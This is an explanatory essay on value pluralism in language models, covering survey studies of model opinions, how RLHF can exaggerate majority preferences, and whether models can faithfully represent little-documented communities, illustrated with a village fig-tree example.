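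In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used 60 everyday requests, such as for help with writing or travel plans, because most people don't use chatbots to fill in surveys. For each request, they prepared a balanced reply and two replies that expressed opposite values, mostly from the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. For example, someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might prefer a reply that draws on faith or a purely secular one. A total of 15,000 people, in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, chose the replies they liked best. The researchers then had 21 models write their own replies and used GPT-4o to classify the values each reply expressed.

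In all five countries, people's choices varied widely on both sides of the balanced replies. The models' English replies fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

Some of the variation among people is probably noise. Each participant saw only 20 of the 60 requests, perhaps seven for each axis, so chance would spread their scores more than the scores of the models, which answered every request. But noise can't explain why all the models lean the same way.

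### How much depends on the question format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that results from surveys of models depend too much on how the questions are laid out. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection, then reversed the order of the options or had the models reply with a number instead of words. Neither change affects the meaning, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison.

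Khan and colleagues also reexamined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original experiment forced the model to choose between saving people in one country and people in another. GPT-4o again favored some countries when the researchers gave it no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when they added one.

They also grouped countries by six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups from only one or two. They did little better than chance, both with people's answers and with the models'. The Inglehart–Welzel map has only two axes, so a model that matches Finland on both may not match it on anything else.

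These are serious problems, but Khan and colleagues' test of question format may exaggerate them because they recorded only each model's top-ranked answer. On a question with four options, a slight change in the probabilities can move the top answer to the next option, which counts as a shift of a third of the scale. Averaging over many formats also reduces the effect of format, and Tao and colleagues used ten wordings for all but their oldest model. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they shuffled the options.

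The lean toward self-expression seems to hold up despite the criticism. It appears in both the multiple-choice answers that Tao and colleagues collected and the free-form replies that Zhang and colleagues collected, so it is unlikely to come from the format alone. The finer comparisons deserve much less trust. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, a difference that another layout could easily reverse. Khan and colleagues say they haven't shown such evaluations to be fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers announce their methods in advance and have others try to overturn the results.

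### How a 60% majority can become 98%

A model can express a narrow range of opinions without having forgotten the others. One possible cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts the raters' choices. Training then adjusts the language model to maximize

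average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β is its weight. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this objective can distort people's preferences even if the reward model captures them perfectly. If the starting model gives answer y with probability π₀(y), and the answer's reward is r(y), the optimum is

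π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring A are exp(r(A) − r(B)). Here those odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the reward difference by ten, which raises the odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, the new one will give A about 58 times as often as B, or about 98% of the time.

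The table shows how often the optimal model gives A for other penalty weights and starting points. The raters' preference for A stays at 60% throughout.

| β | Starting model gives A 20% of the time | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 98% | 99.6% |

Only an evenly split starting model with β = 1 reproduces the raters' 60%. A smaller β exaggerates the majority, while a larger β keeps more of the starting model's bias.

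Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for an extreme case of that second problem. If the starting model never gives an answer, the trained model won't give it either, however much raters approve of it. In their experiments, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters often assigned nearly all of the probability to one of two replies before preference training. They suspect this is partly because longer replies have much lower probabilities.

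The 98% figure rests on several assumptions:

- There are only two possible answers.
- The reward model reproduces the 60–40 split exactly.
- The language model can learn any mixture of the two answers.
- Training continues until it reaches the optimum.

Developers often stop training early, which leaves the model closer to its starting point. The Bradley–Terry model also doesn't distinguish between 60% of raters always preferring A and every rater preferring A 60% of the time. In the first case, a large minority consistently prefers B, but in the second, choices of B may reflect little more than indecision.

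This calculation does not imply that B is removed from the weights. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a user who asks for the case against A may still get B. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the optimum matches the raters' split. With β = 1, this change reduced the mismatch between Llama 2 and its reward model by 29%.

### Similar answers from different models

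Models from different developers may have similar defaults if they are trained on similar text and toward similar preferences. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. They compared the replies with an embedding model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical replies. On 79% of requests, the replies from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

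Two replies can score high without sharing an idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20–32% of pairs of replies to the same request scored above 0.8 even when their ideas differed. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 under a setting meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for different ideas, but the gap is much smaller than in the original comparison, which used replies to unrelated requests that had almost nothing in common.

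Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the metaphors. The river appeared in 90% of replies from 43 of the original study's models and in 80.5% of replies from 15 newer ones. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable set of human replies to show how often they still do. (In the One-Word Census, which did have a human comparison, the models' answers were less varied than the students'.)

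The models could produce other metaphors. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the prompt, for instance by asking for startling imagery without clichés, the most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%, averaged over 12 topics. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so rewording seems to have made existing alternatives more common without adding many new ones.

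Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 replies and compared the ratings with scores from reward models. The scores matched the ratings less well when people disagreed with one another, or when several replies were about equally good. A reward model may therefore score one of two replies higher even when people like them equally, and preference training with a small β would amplify that accidental difference.

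Similar replies also limit what raters can teach a model. If all four replies to a grieving user are secular, a religious rater cannot show that they would have preferred a prayer. Zhang and colleagues tried to train models toward traditional values using replies that 21 models had written independently, but the standard methods worked poorly. Training worked much better when one model wrote four deliberately different replies at once. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

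### Where the default comes from

A model's default opinions could come from its pretraining text, its limited capacity or its post-training. Of the three, researchers can measure the effect of post-training most directly, by testing the same model before and after it.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) at each stage of the training that turned it into Tulu 3. The model received descriptions of real people from 12 countries and predicted their answers to the World Values Survey. This measures how varied the model's answers are when it answers as particular people, which is not quite the same as measuring its default answers. The table shows the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the people's answers.

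| Stage | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 |
| After preference training | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results | 0.60 |

The spread halved during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models express, and that later preference training rarely changes them. The effect described in the calculation about 60% majorities is possible, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause of narrowing in these models. Perhaps showing a model one good answer to each question teaches it to stop varying its answers, though neither study tests this.

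Measurements taken before post-training are hard to interpret. A ratio of 1.22 means that the pretrained model's answers varied more than people's did, and some of that variation may have been random. The three pretrained models in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) hardly varied at all. They chose whichever option came first on at least 94.9% of questions, so the researchers did not treat their answers as values. Part of the apparent change in opinions after post-training may just be the model learning how to answer a survey.

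Post-training pushes different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on cases where a person's preferences conflict with the norms of their culture. Llama and, to a lesser degree, Qwen became more likely to favor the person's preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to favor the norm. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of preference training had no strong effect on which countries' opinions their model's answers resembled. Post-training may therefore narrow the range of answers more consistently than it changes whose opinions they match.

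The pretraining text probably has a larger influence on political leaning. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's main pretraining text and by 6.3 to 1 in its fine-tuning examples. In tests, the software that labeled the documents missed more left-leaning ones than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

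They then asked the models about 239 policy statements, using 72 versions of each to reduce the effect of wording. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, the models' positions closely followed those in their training text (a correlation of 0.88). Most of the models already showed this pattern before post-training.

That timing is good evidence that political defaults begin in pretraining, but Ceron and colleagues did not test whether changing the text would change the opinions. They also covered only eight issues, and some of the agreement could come from positions that are popular almost everywhere. A stronger test would be to train two models that differ only in how often each opinion appears in their pretraining text.

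None of these studies isolates the effect of capacity, which would take models of several sizes with the same pretraining text and post-training. For broad values, though, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that capacity isn't the main limit, because the models had evidently learned traditional and survival values but seldom expressed them unless asked for variety. When models wrote four replies independently, at least one of the four expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. The figure rose to 60% when the prompt asked for four replies that "represent diverse values", without naming any. For survival values, it rose from 30% to 53%.

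Religion and economic security are among the best-documented human concerns, so they are an easy test of what models have learned. A village's views on who may sit under its old fig tree, by contrast, appear in few texts or none. If a model never learned those views, prompting it for more varied opinions will only produce more of the ones it did learn.

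## Can an aligned model faithfully represent people it knows little about?

Suppose a government plans a road that would require cutting down a village's old fig tree, and an official asks a language model what the villagers will think. The model's developer has aligned it, or trained it to behave as intended, and most developers intend their models to treat people of every background fairly. But a model that treats people fairly can still lack information about why the tree matters to the villagers.

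### An argument for doubt

The evidence on rare knowledge suggests an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. To represent a group's perspective faithfully, a model needs to know what its members do, why they do it and what they disagree about.
2. For many groups, few texts contain this knowledge, and outsiders wrote many of those texts.
3. Models learn little from rare text. In place of what they lack, they give whatever is usual in similar cases or whichever account they met most often.
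4. A model asked to represent one of these groups will therefore tend to give an average or an outsider's version, however fairly its developer has trained it to behave.

There is good evidence that many groups have few texts describing them from the inside, and that models fill the gaps with more common material. For example, quality filters give low scores to first-person writing about food and clothes, and a model asked about food in Trinidad and Tobago named nothing that researchers could trace specifically to that country. The claim about what a model needs to know is less certain, because it depends on what the official wants the model to do.

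### Three ways to represent people

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism in models. In the table, x is a question, a is a perspective and G is a group of people.

| Kind | What the model should give | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Every reasonable answer to x | Which views exist and which of them are reasonable |
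| Steerable pluralism | An answer to x that is consistent with a | What people with that perspective do and believe, and why |
| Distributional pluralism | Each answer to x as often as members of G would give it | How many members of G hold each view |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model can produce much of that range from general knowledge. Even if its training text never mentioned the village, it could guess that some people will want the road, some will think the tree sacred and some will miss a place to meet. A long enough list of guesses might well include the villagers' actual reason, that their elders settled disputes under the tree. So a model doesn't always need to know a group well to include its view.

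It is difficult to decide which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They suggest finding such answers with a survey and a minimum level of support. If the survey is national and the minimum is 5%, a view held only by a people who make up 1% of the country is excluded, even if every one of them holds it. Lowering the minimum lets in more views that hardly anyone holds, and a model that presents them all as equals creates a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model could also report how much support each view has, but it can do this only if it knows those levels of support.

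Steering is much more demanding. If the official asks for the case against the road as a villager would put it, a list of guesses isn't enough, because the model has to pick the right reason and leave out the wrong ones. The first premise seems correct for steering.

To match the distribution of opinion in a group, a model needs figures that usually only a survey can provide. If 70% of people nationwide would give up a tree for a road but only 30% of people in a particular village would, a model that uses the national figure for the village is wrong by 40 percentage points, and users can't tell from its answer. Even if a model matches the distribution, a view held by a tenth of the group will appear in only a tenth of its answers, so most users who ask once won't see it.

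### Asking models to speak as somebody else

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested steering by telling four models to "speak from the perspective of" each of 16 American identities, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. The models, all from 2023, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a model of about the same size as Llama 2 whose makers had removed moralizing answers from its training examples.

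One question was what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Others were about political issues on which the groups differ most, such as immigration, and others required a judgment, such as whether a message was offensive.

The researchers also put the questions to 3,200 people, including members of the group who answered for themselves and outsiders who answered as they imagined a member would. With 100 answers from each source, the researchers could check whether a model's answers were more like the members' or the outsiders'. One of the six measures used an embedding model to find the closest human answer in each set. Applying the six measures to four models gave 24 comparisons for the question about life in the group and 48 for the two political questions.

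| Identity | Closer to outsiders on life in the group | Closer to outsiders on politics |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The table counts only statistically significant differences. On politics, the models also sounded more like outsiders when they spoke as members of Generation Z (27 of 48) and as women (26 of 48). On the judgment tasks, the identity made little difference to anyone's answers. All six measures use the same answers, so 23 of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments.

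Responding about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it couldn't fully see the images of crowds at the border. Blind people have opinions about immigration policy like everyone else, and a sighted person trying to imagine blindness might write such a response.

White Americans are among the best-documented people in the world, so a shortage of text can't explain the results in their row. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race because they treat it as the norm, so much of the text containing the words "White person" comes from others. Web pages rarely identify their authors' backgrounds, so a model learns what people write about a group more easily than what its members write. The argument left out this cause, which can keep a group's own words out of what a model associates with its name even when the group publishes a great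 deal.

The study also suggests a partial remedy. When the researchers replaced "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name typical of the group, such as Darnell Pierre, most models' answers moved closer to those of real members, though not all the way. The names made less difference for White men and women. Some of the relevant knowledge was evidently in the models' weights, but the label did not bring it out. This resembles the recall failures with facts from Wikipedia. But names help only if the training text contains plenty of writing by people with such names, which is unlikely for the people of a village.

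The comparison may be a little unfair to the models. Like the outsiders, they were told to speak as a member of the group, while real members just answered the questions. Anyone told to speak as a blind person is likely to bring up blindness. The researchers removed explicit identity words before comparing answers, but that wouldn't remove a remark about images of the border.

### Why the answers were so alike

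The models also flattened the groups, giving answers that varied less than the members' own. This held for all four models, on every question and by nearly every measure. One measure counted how many of five categories the answers covered, and 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. This measure is less reliable than the others because people categorized their own answers, while GPT-3.5 categorized the models'. When answering as non-binary people, the models often gave complaints about others ignoring their pronouns. Real participants described more complicated situations, and one used both "he" and "they".

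Raising the temperature to 1.4 made GPT-4's wording so random that it wrote nonsense, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to the loss that training minimizes, which they think favors giving the most likely answer. This seems wrong, at least for pretraining. Suppose 60% of a group would say A and 40% would say B. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average loss of 0.97 bits, while one that flattens the group's opinions by giving A a probability of 0.99 has a higher average loss of 2.67 bits. Sorensen and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite of Wang's view, that pretraining on more text from a group should help a model learn its range of opinion.

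Post-training is a more likely cause. All four models had been through it, and Ziaei found that the spread of a model's answers halved during supervised fine-tuning. Rarity could still contribute, because a model that hasn't learned how Black women's experiences differ from White women's has to treat them alike. Wang and colleagues predict that newer models won't easily overcome these limits, but if post-training causes most of the flattening, developers could reduce it without finding new text.

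### When steering works

Steering can work fairly well for large groups and broad values. Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models on a map of cultural values and also told them which country's people to answer as. With GPT-4 and later models, this brought answers closer to real survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories, depending on the model, but didn't help for the rest. Durmus and colleagues found that a similar prompt moved their model's answers towards those of people in the named country, though sometimes by relying on stereotypes.

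Models can also express neglected values without being told who holds them. They did so when Zhang and colleagues asked them for four replies with diverse values.

Developers can also train this behavior into a model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods, including reward models fitted to one person and a technique that adapts a model to a group's preferences from a few examples. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, paired a general model with smaller ones, each trained for a particular community, and used another model to summarize their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to cover a range of views.

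If a small model can learn to lay out several views, the skill must take little capacity. But learning the skill doesn't teach the model the views themselves. A model for the fig tree's village would need text written by the villagers, and a set of community models can only include communities for which somebody has collected text.

A model may also get the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) steered models towards the policies of different organizations and checked both their decisions and their reasoning. In one area, models made the right decision about equally often even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organization's reasoning. Similarly, a model might correctly predict that the villagers will oppose felling the tree, but base this on the false assumption that they worship it. The official would then offer a concession that doesn't address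 their actual objection.

A wide range of answers doesn't guarantee that a model represents people faithfully either. Wang and colleagues compared several ways to make GPT-4 and the other models give more varied answers, and demographic labels were never necessary. For most models, the best method was to supply a random invented biography, with details such as a cat named George. Star signs worked well for Wizard Vicuna, but they can make answers more varied without bringing them closer to what real people would say.

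### Do broad values take many facts?

One could reply to this argument that a model needs little knowledge to represent people's broad values. This is right about storage. If we divide each axis of the map that Tao and colleagues used into 50 steps, a country's position takes about 11 bits to store, and all 107 countries and territories take about 1,200 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, about 600 parameters could hold them.

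Even the opinions of individual villages would take up little of a model's capacity. Recording the share of residents who agree with a statement, to the nearest 5 percentage points, takes 4.4 bits. For 100 statements and 10,000 villages, that is 4.4 million bits, less than 0.01% of the capacity of a model with 32 billion parameters. But nobody has asked the villagers about the 100 statements, and even if somebody had, the results would probably appear in too few places in the training text for a model to learn them.

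Broad values also don't answer most specific questions. People in a religious region that respects its elders are more likely to defend an old tree, but this is consistent with both the colonial officer's story and the villagers'. This reply therefore works for questions that general values settle, such as whether a grieving user might welcome a prayer, but fails for questions that depend on local history.

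### Letting people speak for themselves

A second reply is that users can state their own views, so the model needn't have learned them. This is often the best solution for someone who is talking to the model. A villager who writes that the elders settle disputes at the tree has given the model the most important fact in one sentence.

In October 2026, OpenAI added guidance on this situation to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that models should distinguish what a user said from what they inferred, and should ask or state their assumption when something is unclear or sensitive. They shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference, and an inferred preference should never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. A model that followed this guidance would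 accept the villager's explanation instead of classing the villager as a tree worshipper.

Stating one's views takes more effort, however, for users from little-documented communities. When they ask for wedding advice, they must first explain their customs, which a user from Ohio can mostly skip, and then notice when the model's advice is based on someone else's customs.

The reply also doesn't help people who aren't in the conversation. The official asks about the villagers because they aren't there. Wang and colleagues mention that 37% of the world's people had never used the internet, and nobody in that group can correct a model. A villager who does take part gives only one person's view. If the young people want the road because the nearest hospital is two hours away, a model steered by an elder's account won't represent them.

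Developers or users can also supply documents, from which a model can learn reasons as well as dates. Several accounts are better than one, since an archive written only by the elders would leave out their argument with the young people. But the official would need to know that the archive exists, and if a search finds only the officer's report, the outsider's version will look well sourced.

Both remedies narrow the argument's conclusion. A model can represent people it learned nothing about in training if they take part in the conversation or it includes something they wrote. Otherwise, the conclusion mostly holds for questions about local reasons and disagreements.

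### Graders with the same gaps

Developers can correct misrepresentations during post-training or testing only if someone recognizes them. Human raters from outside the community being described have no reason to doubt a fluent paragraph about tree worship. A reward model learns from those raters, and an automated grader is usually another language model trained on much the same web pages.

A shared gap can let an error through, and it can also lead preference training to almost eliminate a true account that the model has learned. Suppose a model gives the villagers' explanation, which is true, in 25% of its answers and the officer's in 75%, and a reward model rates the officer's version as slightly more plausible, scoring it 0.2 higher. Under the formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty of β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the officer's version by e², or about 7.4. The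 villagers' explanation then appears in only 4% of answers, even though no rater intended any harm.

Adding graders doesn't help if they learned from the same sources. Ten models that all learned from the officer's report will agree, which may look like confirmation.

Developers know of related problems. To compare the public's preferences with its own rules, OpenAI asked people to rank four answers to each prompt, then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. It warned that the model is biased in how it interprets the rules, partly because its earlier training on human preferences probably affects how it reads them. Anthropic says that Claude uses the company's constitution, which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from Claude, to construct many kinds of synthetic training data. When such data describe a community that Claude knows little about,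 they can only contain what Claude already believes about it.

Neither company's account shows that this has harmed a particular group, and for most subjects a grader doesn't need local knowledge. To measure any harm, researchers could adapt Wang and colleagues' design. Members of a community would answer questions for themselves, outsiders would imitate them, and each grader would choose the better answer without knowing who wrote it. A grader that preferred the imitations would be unfit to judge how well a model represents that community. The test needs only a few dozen participants for each community, but researchers would have to find and pay them.

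### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI organized the October 2026 Model Spec around five values, the most important of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that users and developers can change most of the defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that models should follow relevant social norms and be truthful about what they know and what they are unsure of.

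OpenAI also tells its models to help users reflect, but not to treat a prediction of what someone might eventually choose as a choice already made (quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz, 2026). This guidance concerns users, developers and OpenAI itself, but it would be natural to extend it to the villagers, who should decide for themselves whether to object to the road.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that by good values they mean genuine care combined with the practical wisdom to apply it, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". They want Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want and to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of principles for action and the constitution as a description of character, and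 thinks the two have become more different.

When a model relies on judgment, it matters more whose judgment it is. Pourdavood points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that specific groups of people write constitutions, so a model trained on one may reflect its writers' cultural perspectives. The same could happen with a list of rules, especially one that tells a model to follow "relevant" norms.

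Missing knowledge limits how well a model can comply with either document, though it affects some requirements much more than others. A model needs no knowledge of the village to do what a user has clearly asked for, but it does need that knowledge to follow the village's social norms. Even a well-intentioned model drafting the official's letter to the villagers has to know whether to address the oldest resident, the elected head or everyone at once. Askell and colleagues attribute most foreseeable failures to limited knowledge of the world, harmful values or a lack of wisdom.

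Honesty about uncertainty can help only if the model recognizes when it knows little about a village. It would be as confident about the five villages with unusual harvests as about the other 95, and training on four versions of the officer's report would give it grounds for that confidence. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, but more training on the Spec alone wouldn't fix this failure to recognize ignorance.

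A model could do better by considering who wrote its sources. It could tell the official that the published accounts of the tree go back to a colonial report, that it can cite none by the villagers, and that someone should ask them before the road is planned. To give that answer, the model must have learned where the story came from, but it needn't have learned what the tree means to anyone.
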